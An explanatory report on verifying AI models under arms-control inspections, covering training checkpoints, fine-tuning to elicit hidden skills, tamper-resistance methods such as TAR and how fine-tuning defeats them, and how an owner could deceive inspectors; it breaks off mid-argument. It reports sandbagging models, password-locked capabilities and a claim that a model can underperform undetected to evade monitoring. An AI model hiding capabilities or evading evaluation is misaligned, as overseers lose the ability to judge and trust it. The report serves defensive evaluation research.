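# Inspecting AI training checkpoints and logs to evaluate models before they are hardened against fine-tuning

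## What are training checkpoints, and why would an inspector ask for them?

A training checkpoint is a copy of an AI model that its developer saves partway through training. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps over weeks or months. Developers save checkpoints mostly so that they can resume from the last one after a failure. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B used about 16,000 processors for 54 days and had a failure every 2.8 hours, as Maurya, Rafique and colleagues note in *DataStates-LLM* (2026). When training is over, the old checkpoints remain as a record of what the model was like at earlier points.

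A record of a model's training could help someone who has to judge the model without trusting its maker, such as a state that has agreed with a rival to limit their AI systems. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that countries building militarily significant AI may not believe each other's claims about what it can do, which makes limits hard to coordinate. Under an agreement with inspections, the owner of a model (a state, or a developer on its territory) submits it for testing by inspectors from the other side. The inspectors also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. This can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. An owner with something to hide could harden the model beforehand, altering it so that the fine-tuning fails. An inspector would therefore naturally ask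 for a checkpoint from before the hardening.

### From random numbers to a released model

Developers who publish everything give the clearest public view of how a large language model is made. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code, logs and every stage's checkpoints for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The weights start as random numbers. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error, called the loss. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 44 days. A developer can keep a series of checkpoints from this stage, along with a log of the loss, the settings, and the order of the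 data. Storing the order takes almost no space, because the software shuffles the data using a seed, a starting number that lets anyone with the same data and code reproduce the shuffle.

The developer then trains the model further on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. The Olmo team calls the main part of this stage midtraining. It used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and was followed by a stretch of training on long documents. The whole stage took about two and a half days. The developer saves the same things as in pretraining, but the checkpoints can look very different. *How2Everything* (2026) reports how successive checkpoints of a small predecessor, OLMo 2 1B, scored on a test of writing step-by-step instructions. The score rose from 0.06 early in pretraining to 1.59 at the end, some 1.9 million steps later, and was 6.39 after midtraining. Pretraining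 had used 4 trillion tokens and midtraining used 50 billion, so the score rose fourfold over a stage that added only about one percent more data. This complicates an inspector's work, because an ability can appear late in training and develop quickly.

The developer then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a rollout, which is an answer or a whole sequence of actions, and a program or another model scores it. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model generates this training data during the training run, so a developer who wants a record has to save the rollouts and their scores as they occur. Some developers review this material. For example, the Claude 4 system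 card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, includes a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning.

For the first Olmo 3 model of this size, these stages took about 9 days out of 56. The team then continued reinforcement learning on fewer processors for another 21 days and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1.

Safety training, which includes teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, has no fixed place in the sequence. A developer can mix refusals into the example answers, reward them in reinforcement learning, or add a separate stage at the end. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training and a final stage of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The developer again saves checkpoints, settings and data, including the prompts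 that the model should refuse.

A developer can release a model by publishing its final weights, or by keeping them and selling access. Developers who sell access usually add protections outside the weights. For example, Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that safety instructions in the system prompt, a fixed text placed before each conversation, further strengthened the model's handling of harmful requests. An inspector who gets only the public product is therefore testing the model and these protections together.

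The chain of checkpoints and stages behind a model is its lineage. A lineage can be a straight line, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes eight stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous one produced. The first stage started from another developer's base model, so an inspector would have to ask that developer for earlier checkpoints. Lineages can also branch and rejoin. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of six fully open models, the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate experts in search, tool use and other fields, merged their weights into one model, and then fine-tuned it. In that case, "the checkpoint from before the last stage" would be several files.

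### What a checkpoint contains

The weights alone are enough to run a model, test it and fine-tune it. They are not enough to resume its training exactly, because the software that updates the weights, the optimizer, has a memory of its own. Most developers use an optimizer from the Adam family. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, give its update for each weight $W$ as

$$W(t) \leftarrow W(t-1) - lr(t)\cdot\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

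$lr$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. $m$ is a running average of the gradients, the directions in which recent data pushed this weight, and $v$ is a running average of their squares. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two models have identical weights but different $m$ and $v$, their weights will change differently when trained on the same data. If a developer restarts training without the saved $m$ and $v$, the updates can be noisy or jump sharply.

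This memory, the optimizer state, is large. The working copy of each weight takes two bytes, while $m$, $v$ and a high-precision master copy of the weight take four bytes each. The total is fourteen bytes per weight, which is why Sun and colleagues say a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, Maurya and colleagues measured 13 gigabytes of weights, 82 gigabytes of optimizer state, and a few dozen megabytes of other data, such as settings and random seeds. An owner could therefore plausibly claim that it saved space by keeping only the weights from its old checkpoints. Inspectors could still test those weights, but they could not use them to repeat the owner's training faithfully.

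A group at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm has shown that outsiders with a full record of a model's training can resume it at a chosen point and follow the same recipe to the end. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) took the published OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from just before midtraining, with its optimizer state, reconstructed the original data order from the seed, and reran the whole stage of 23,852 updates. They replaced 0.2% of the pieces of training text with their own to study what traces a single document leaves in a model, so their run does not test whether an exact repetition ends at the same weights.

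Choi and colleagues called the complete record a training transcript and wrote it as $T = \{D, M, \mathcal{W}\}$. $D$ is the training data in order. $M$ is everything else needed to reproduce the run, such as the choice of optimizer, the random seeds and possibly details of the hardware. $\mathcal{W} = (W_0, W_1, \dots, W^*)$ is the series of checkpoints from the starting weights to the final ones. The idea came from proof-of-learning, in which someone offers such a record as evidence that they trained a model. Because a transcript is only a declaration by its owner, it can contain deliberately false information.

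Leading companies publish far less than this. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of text as a ticked box for more than 10 trillion tokens and describes the kinds of text in one sentence. Fully open developers publish much more. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for instance, has a separate public repository for each post-training stage so that others can inspect the lineage one checkpoint at a time. Its developers released these voluntarily and had no rival to deceive.

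### Why inspectors fine-tune a model

A model that does badly on a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Testers can draw out a skill with better prompts, tools, or fine-tuning, which is called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that on certain tasks, changing the elicitation method affected results much more than changing the model version did.

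So a test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A treaty limit needs an upper bound, which no list of prompts can supply, since nobody can try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how far prompting can underestimate a model's ability. A Llama 3 model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. When it was trained with one method to lose that knowledge, its score fell to 24%, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompting attacks raised the score to 38%. The best attack that altered the model's weights or internal activity raised it to 71%, so an inspector who used only prompts would have reported about half the score the model could reach.

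Fine-tuning helps because it acts on the weights directly, and it costs very little compared with training a model from scratch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it gives a more reliable upper bound than testing by prompts. The reasoning is roughly that if inspectors train the model on examples of the task at least as intensively as any likely user would, and its score stays below some level $u$, then $u$ is a fair estimate of the ceiling. This holds only if the examples were good, the training was long enough, and nothing in the model blocked the training from working.

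Fine-tuning can also restore the performance of models deliberately trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, some of which did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, limited at first to prompting, reading transcripts and measuring the models' internal activity, classified one of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task then restored the full performance of every underperforming model. The experimenters caution that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability in other ways.

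Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models, presumably because a little training teaches a model new skills as well as revealing those it already had. This is tolerable when the score is used as an upper bound on the model's abilities, since the error is on the side of caution. But it makes a rise after fine-tuning much weaker evidence that an owner has been hiding something.

### A hardened model from state A

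In an imaginary case, states A and B have agreed that neither will deploy a model above a certain level of skill at attacking computer networks. A trains a model for sixty days, spends the last seven hardening it against fine-tuning, and submits the final weights to inspectors from B. The model scores low when they test it, and still scores low after they fine-tune it on good examples of network attacks. Either the model lacks the skill or the hardening is stopping the fine-tuning from bringing it out, and B may not be able to tell which from the final weights alone.

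A might only have trained the model to refuse during that week. The model would then still have the skill but decline to use it, as is routine for commercial models. Developers routinely get around this by testing a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5, the fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign on its own.

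A might instead have tried to remove the knowledge, as in the biology experiment. Researchers call this unlearning, but the term is an overstatement, since Che and colleagues could undo the best methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. B's inspectors would probably get past refusals or unlearning with the methods they already have.

Making the weights resist fine-tuning directly undermines the inspectors' method. One technique, Tamper Attack Resistance, trains a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune it. In the same biology experiment, it held the score to 36% under the strongest attack, though the model could barely write fluently afterwards. A may have a legitimate reason to harden a model, such as preventing thieves from using it for harm, so finding a hardened model does not by itself prove that anyone cheated.

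B could ask for the checkpoint from day 53, before the hardening began, and fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues list access to checkpoints, alongside helpful-only models, as a form of black-box access for outside evaluators, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies. B would also need permission to train the checkpoint.

Even with that permission, B has to determine whether the day-53 checkpoint shows what the final model hides, and whether the checkpoint can be trusted. If A kept teaching the model to attack networks while hardening it, the checkpoint will be weaker than the final model, and B's ceiling on the final model's ability will be too low. A also chooses which file to hand over, so the file could come from a different, less capable model, or from one that A had secretly hardened on day 20.

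## How well does late hardening withstand an inspector's fine-tuning?

State B needs the day-53 checkpoint only if A's final week of hardening would defeat fine-tuning by B's inspectors. Judging by the published methods, it probably would not, provided that the inspectors can try many kinds of fine-tuning and A still wants a working model. Fine-tuning can undo most hardening methods, and the one that has resisted it best damages the model so badly that few owners would want to use it. But B cannot simply rely on this, because A may have an unpublished method, and B's inspectors may run out of time or money before they find the fine-tuning that would undo it.

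### Abilities that are hidden but not hardened

One correct demonstration was enough to unlock the password-protected models described above. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) had already tested how widely this works in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models that imitated a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model so little to learn from. When the researchers locked several subjects with different passwords, demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too.

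The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models fine-tuned on a weaker model's answers outperformed that model but often did far worse than they could with the password. B's inspectors would therefore need examples of network attacks roughly as good as those A's model can carry out, and they may have none if A is ahead in the field. Reinforcement learning can replace demonstrations, but only if the model sometimes produces a good attempt for the inspectors to reward.

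Greenblatt and colleagues did not build their locks to withstand fine-tuning, but they point out that an owner who wanted to deceive auditors might. Their experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well a model that A has hardened would withstand fine-tuning.

### How TAR makes a model resist fine-tuning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the hardening technique mentioned earlier. TAR was designed for developers who publish their weights and want to stop users from restoring dangerous knowledge, but a state could also use it to hide a skill from inspectors.

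TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with ordinary unlearning. The training software then copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the forbidden subject for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It tests the copy on that subject, calculates which change to the weights would make the copy worse at it, and applies that change to the original model. It repeats this process with other simulated attacks. After 750 rounds, fine-tuning the original model should no longer restore the knowledge.

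In symbols, the software looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when that attack has failed. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the simulated attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text has changed little. The two $\lambda$ values set the relative weight of the two terms. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the first term four times the weight of the second.

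The results depended heavily on the definition of a failed attack. When the software rewarded high prediction error in the copy, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and later steps recovered the knowledge. Rewarding uncertainty instead, so that the copy spread its predictions over many possible words, blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They used 28 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 1,000 steps by default and 5,000 in some cases. The table shows the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where random guessing would score 25%.

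| Subject | Original model | After TAR | After TAR and fine-tuning (average of 28 attacks) | Best competing method after fine-tuning (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 57.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 39.4% |

This also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 10 to 12 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for an ordinary model trained to refuse.

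An inspector needs only one attack to work, so an average over 28 attacks is the wrong figure to use. TAR failed against two of the 28. Both used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of all of them. Tamirisa and colleagues reported these failures themselves and expected that later work could easily fix them.

### What later testers found

Che and colleagues tested eight methods of removing biology knowledge, and only TAR mostly resisted fine-tuning. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its biology score by more than 10 points. But the TAR model scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of open-ended conversation, against 0.78 for the original model, so Che and colleagues considered its resistance unremarkable. For every method that kept the model useful, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points. For six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights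 recovered more than 25 points.

They ran these attacks mainly to find out whether tampering is a good way to evaluate a model. On 64 of 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompting attacks. They then tried prompting attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had developed and kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. For B, this means that a score after fine-tuning will usually be at least as high as a user could reach with prompts the inspectors never thought of. All 65 models came from the same Llama 3 model, so the proportions could differ for other models.

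*TAMPERTEST*, a workshop paper by Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), fine-tunes models on hazardous biology for 500 steps and tests them every 100 steps. The score at each test multiplies the model's error rate on dangerous questions by its accuracy on general ones, so a model cannot do well by forgetting everything. TAR came last of eleven models, with about 0.15 over the whole run, against 0.36 for the best. Its error rate on the biology questions averaged 92%. Random guessing among four answers would be wrong only 75% of the time, so the TAR model was probably often failing to give a usable answer, and an inspector should not take its high error rate as evidence that it doesn't know biology.

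The ranking is otherwise a weak test of knowledge removal, because eight of the eleven models were ordinary releases with no knowledge removed. Small differences in score also mean little. A Llama 3 model hardened by another method scored 0.321, only 0.005 more than an unhardened Llama 3.1 model at 0.316, yet changing just the number of examples in each step moved the unhardened model's score by 0.022.

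The main challenge to TAR's reported durability comes from an undated forum post, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, which claims that several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo TAR. The original paper reports that TAR withstood 5,000 steps. These results are hard to reconcile unless the attacks differed, which they probably did, since two attacks in the original tests also defeated TAR. The attacks by Che and colleagues lasted at most 16 steps, so they can't be used to choose between the two figures.

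### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *TAMPERBENCH*, presented at a conference in August 2026. They took 21 models with published weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the largest with 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened, including a TAR version. The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful examples, and one altered its internal activity without changing its weights.

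For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. A grading program measured harmfulness by scoring the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied.

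All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attacks. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Of the hardened versions, TAR lowered the worst score most clearly, by 0.12. But even before any tampering, it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the unhardened model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

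The 10% limit is useful to an inspector as well as to a benchmark. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and chose whichever settings produced the most harmful-looking answers, one Qwen model's general score fell from 59% to 18%. Fine-tuning that severe damages the model, so a low score on a dangerous skill afterwards might only reflect the damage. B's inspectors would have to retest general ability after each attempt and discard any that broke the model.

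The team also hardened three models itself, using seven methods. Four of the methods left the average harm score within 0.04 of the unhardened figure on two of the models. Two others nearly destroyed the general ability of the Llama models, yet the average harm score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial, where one attack with 64 harmful examples brought the harm score to 0.86 for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and 0.93 for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, both above the scores of their 8-billion-weight relatives.

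These experiments measure refusals, so the tampering only has to change whether a model complies, not recover hidden knowledge. Hossain and colleagues leave out methods that aim to remove knowledge from a model, which are closer to what A would want. The best evidence on those methods is still from Che and colleagues, and it comes from one small model and multiple-choice questions about biology. None of the hardening experiments tests a long practical task such as breaking into a computer network, so B would be extrapolating from easier cases.

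The benchmark also compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with the assistants that developers made from them. In the Qwen3 family, the assistants were slightly harder to corrupt. The 4-billion-weight assistant averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, while its base model averaged 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the assistants were easier to corrupt, mostly at the smallest size. After tampering, the Llama assistants refused about as often as their base models but gave better answers when they complied, so the score partly measures skill at answering. Ordinary post-training therefore has no consistent effect that B could allow for.

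Hossain and colleagues write that papers on hardening often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find resistance to only several hundred. Their source is a survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which gives the claims in examples and the outside findings in steps. Part of the gap may come from this difference in units, because one step usually uses several examples. At eight examples per step, 4,000 examples make only 500 steps. For TAR, the gap is real if the forum post is right, because TAR's developers counted in steps.

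### When the inspectors have to stop

So far, late hardening mostly raises the cost of an inspection, and often not by much. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That estimate is for someone with a published model and a free choice of methods. B's inspectors would be working on a far larger model, perhaps on A's premises and against a deadline. A search as thorough as the one in TamperBench would take 360 attempts, 40 for each of nine kinds of tampering.

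Inspectors with a small fine-tuning budget can mistake an unsafe model for a safe one. Hossain and colleagues tuned a hardening method called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. On an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, Booster cut the harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A full-strength attack on the same hardened model raised the score to at least 0.82.

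Inspectors also cannot safely stop fine-tuning when progress stops. In one of the attacks on TAR, the prediction error levelled off after 200 steps and stayed flat for the remaining 800, although TAR was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning all along. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models did not degrade steadily under attack and sometimes recovered for a while, so the result also depends on the step at which testers measure it.

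More fine-tuning helps B's inspectors only up to a point. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning, on enough data, will undo any model's safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues, however, left out attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because such attackers could train their own model. The same reasoning applies to B. If A's model crosses the treaty's limit after 50 steps, it very likely had the skill already, but if that takes many thousands of steps, B's inspectors may have taught it the skill, and A would have good grounds to dispute the finding.

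A also has an easier task than the developers these methods were designed for, who publish their models' weights and have to withstand every attacker indefinitely. A only has to withstand one team until the inspection ends, and if the treaty specifies how that team will fine-tune, A can train the model against exactly those attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues found that they could patch particular weaknesses this way, and that training against longer attacks made the resistance last longer. They trained against attacks of 64 steps, and a state would have the resources to train against much longer ones.

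Any estimate of how much a secret method could add is a guess. The forum post argues that weights which resist fine-tuning must be hard to find, because TAR searches for them directly, with full control over the training and the data, and still fails. This is a reasonable argument against expecting a large secret lead, but the post concedes that current methods may be much worse than future ones. Casper and colleagues also see room for improvement, because existing methods train against only a narrow range of attacks. They say there may be a basic limit to how deeply any late training can remove knowledge, but nobody has shown that one exists.

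B's best clue to hardening is the model's general ability. If A used something like TAR, the model would probably do badly at ordinary tasks too, and the inspectors could ask why a state had spent sixty days training it. If the model does well at everything except network attacks, and fine-tuning doesn't change that before the inspectors run out of time, they can report how hard they tried and what score they reached, but not that the skill is absent.

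## Does testing an earlier checkpoint get around late hardening?

Testing an earlier checkpoint does get around late hardening, because the hardening is not in that file. B's inspectors can fine-tune A's day-53 checkpoint as if the last week had never happened. But the score they get belongs to a model that A did not submit. Call the checkpoint C. A low score on C puts a ceiling on the submitted model only under these conditions:

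1. A started hardening after it saved C.
2. C already had the skill that B is looking for, if the submitted model has it.
3. C responds normally to fine-tuning.
4. If A trained the skill further after saving C, inspectors can repeat that training on C without the hardening.
5. The submitted model really descends from C.

If C already had the whole skill, B has no later training to repeat.

A high score on C needs much less supporting evidence than a low one. If C crosses the treaty's limit after fifty steps of fine-tuning, A owns a model that crosses the limit, whatever A did to it afterwards and whether or not the submitted model descends from it. The difficulties below therefore mostly concern low scores, which are also what a cheating owner would try to produce.

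### How developers compare models before and after safety measures

AI companies already run a milder version of this test by comparing a model's test results before and after "mitigations", which are safety measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that neither test can replace the other. Testing before mitigations shows how much harm someone could do after getting past the safety measures, and testing afterward shows how well those measures work.

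Bowen and colleagues found that few companies reported results for both the unrestricted and the finished model. OpenAI did so for o1, while Anthropic reported only on a "low-refusal" version of Claude and Google only on the finished Gemini 1.5. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the unrestricted models, so they estimated knowledge from harmless chemistry questions that would not trigger refusals, and willingness to help from 39 dangerous ones. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. A tester who had asked only the dangerous questions could have mistaken o1's refusals for ignorance.

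In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from published models. Most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. After the researchers fine-tuned them on a few dozen examples, or deleted the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions barely changed.

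The researchers then multiplied accuracy by compliance as a rough measure of how dangerous each model was in practice. With safety training intact, the result stayed below 0.05 for four of the five Llama models, including the smallest (1 billion weights) and the largest (405 billion). Once they removed the safety training, the result rose with model size. Someone who tested only the safeguarded models would have judged the smallest and largest to be about equally harmless.

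Ordinary safety training therefore seems to leave a skill in place, and B's inspectors could strip the refusals from the submitted model without an earlier checkpoint. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models hardened against fine-tuning, and nobody in these comparisons was teaching the model new skills at the same time.

Some developers now also test earlier versions and variants of a model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several training snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. B could adopt the same rule. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had another model look for signs of deliberate underperformance in 1,000 test transcripts drawn from two partly trained snapshots, the final model and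 a helpful-only snapshot. Staff also checked by hand where scores had fallen a lot between earlier and later checkpoints. Anthropic found no explicit cases of deliberate underperformance. This shows that the procedure is practical, but Anthropic was checking its own model and chose the snapshots itself, so it doesn't show that the procedure would work on an unwilling owner.

### Finding where the hardening began

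B has only A's word that hardening began on day 53. If A really began on day 20, fine-tuning will fail on C for the same reason it failed on the submitted model. B will then have two low scores that seem to confirm each other.

The inspectors can look for the start of hardening themselves by fine-tuning checkpoints from across the lineage on the same examples for the same number of steps, then giving each one the same test. The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026), a fully open Chinese model with 7 billion weights, did this to track their model's progress. Scores after fine-tuning rose strongly over training, though not at every checkpoint. In a hardened lineage, B would expect the score on network attacks to rise and then drop while general ability held up. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly suggests comparing a model with earlier trends, but adds that many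 skills may develop too unpredictably for a departure from the trend to prove much.

If A saved 500 checkpoints, B can find where the score after fine-tuning drops without testing them all. Suppose the inspectors know that one early checkpoint scores high after fine-tuning and the last one scores low. They test the checkpoint halfway between. If it scores high, the drop came later, and if it scores low, the drop came earlier. Each test halves the interval, and since $2^9 = 512$, about nine tests narrow it to two neighbouring checkpoints. With 500 checkpoints spread evenly over sixty days, those two are less than three hours apart.

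B can then ask for the data and code from just those three hours. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes a similar request, but to find out when a model began to pursue hidden goals. The developer and the outside evaluator pick two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, and the developer shares only the training data from between them. An owner worried about its secrets might accept this more readily than a demand for the whole record.

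The halving method assumes that scores start high, then drop once and stay low. But early checkpoints also score low, because the model has not learned the skill yet. An inspector who gets a low score at the halfway point therefore can't tell from that score alone whether to look earlier or later. If A hardened the model before it was any good at network attacks, there may be no high score anywhere in the lineage.

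A could also harden the model gradually over several weeks, so that no two neighbouring checkpoints differ by much. It could harden the model, undo the hardening for a while and then harden it again, in which case halving would find only one of the drops. If A merged several models into one, the inspectors would have to search each branch.

Random variation can also send the search the wrong way. Some of the ZGCM-1 team's tests on unmodified checkpoints had only 50 questions, so a single answer moved the score by two points. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that found that differences in prompt format, software or the settings for choosing each next word can also change a reasoning score. One wrong call puts the inspectors in the wrong half of the lineage, and later tests won't correct the mistake. If each call has a 95% chance of being right, the chance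 that all nine are right is 63%.

B would probably do better to test about 22 evenly spaced checkpoints at once, and then another 22 inside the interval where the score drops. This takes 44 tests instead of nine, but only two rounds, and the first round would also show whether the score declines gradually or drops several times. This approach is better for inspectors with plenty of processors and a deadline.

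### Does the checkpoint respond normally to fine-tuning?

Even a checkpoint from before the hardening can score below its true ability. According to Redwood Research, a low score after fine-tuning can count as an upper limit on a model's ability only if three conditions hold. A model that would hold back in the test must also hold back during fine-tuning, so that the training can act on this behaviour. The training must penalise holding back, and the penalty must remove it.

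Human demonstrations may not penalise it, because a model's best method may look nothing like a person's. A model trained to copy people could then do worse than it would have done on its own. Redwood gives the example of AI agents that checked their score on research tasks about eight times as often as human experts did. Inspectors could use reinforcement learning instead, but a model might avoid trying its best methods, leaving nothing good to reward. Redwood thinks people could often fix this by telling the model which method to try. That is harder if A's model knows attacks that B's experts have never thought of.

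The result also depends on which tasks inspectors choose for training. If they have ten dangerous tasks and train the model on five, it could perform honestly on those and hold back on one of the others. Redwood doubted that the models of its time could hold back so selectively. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers push it to evade monitoring.

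B also can't assume that one checkpoint will respond to fine-tuning like another. Hossain and colleagues found no consistent difference between base models and assistants in how easily fine-tuning corrupts them. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares checkpoints that had the same final safety training and refused almost every harmful request. They responded differently to the same later training, depending on whether their earlier training had included harmful material.

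Inspectors therefore need a control. Redwood recommends trying the method first on a model that hides a known skill, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with passwords. B could train a copy of C to hide a skill such as finding bugs in software, then apply the planned fine-tuning. If that did not restore the skill, a low score on network attacks would be very weak evidence that the model can't carry them out. The control skill should be close to the forbidden one, because hardening can target a single subject and leave the rest of the model easy to train. Redwood cautions that a model trained to underperform may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms of its own accord, and that nobody can run this check for a skill the model has never been seen to use.

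Fine-tuning can also do damage that a simple test misses. In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, it typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions by 10 to 30 percentage points but hardly changed multiple-choice scores. Breaking into a network takes a long series of good decisions, so this damage could make B's score for C too low even if the fine-tuning had removed every obstacle.

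### When the owner kept teaching the model

A test of C can only show what C could do when A saved it, so it may greatly understate what the finished model can do. The ZGCM-1 team briefly fine-tuned two checkpoints on the same data and tested them on a set of competition mathematics problems. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining solved 35.8%, and the one from the end of midtraining solved 74.1%, though a little of the gain may come from the later checkpoint going through the data three times instead of twice. The finished model, after full supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 97.1%. An inspector who had fine-tuned the pretraining checkpoint and reported 36% as the ceiling would have been 61 points too low.

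More fine-tuning of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. The same 74.1% score appears in another of the team's experiments, which used about two million fine-tuning examples, and the scores on three other tests also match. If both results came from the same run, the "short" fine-tuning was already far larger than most inspectors could manage.

The size of the error depends on the skill. ZGCM-1 was pretrained on 4.2 trillion tokens. By 2.5 trillion, it had made 92% of its total pretraining gain on a test of general knowledge, but just over three-quarters of its gain on a coding test. Attacking networks is more like coding than like recalling facts, so an earlier checkpoint would probably give B a better idea of what A's model knows about networks than of how well it can break into them.

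Reinforcement learning widens the gap further, because it trains a model to finish long tasks. For its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave two models a day to plan a protein-design project that should end with 30 designs. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs once and nothing the other time, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for rating Opus 5 as the weaker model. An inspector would want to know whether later training had fixed this, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to stop checking and hand in its work.

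### Branching from the checkpoint

The remedy is to branch from C. Inspectors load C, run the training that A did afterwards to make the model more capable, leave out the hardening, and then fine-tune and test the result. Call this new model $C^{+}$ and the submitted one $F$. B's argument then has two steps:

$$\text{skill}(F)\;\le\;\text{skill}(C^{+})\;\le\;s(C^{+})+\delta$$

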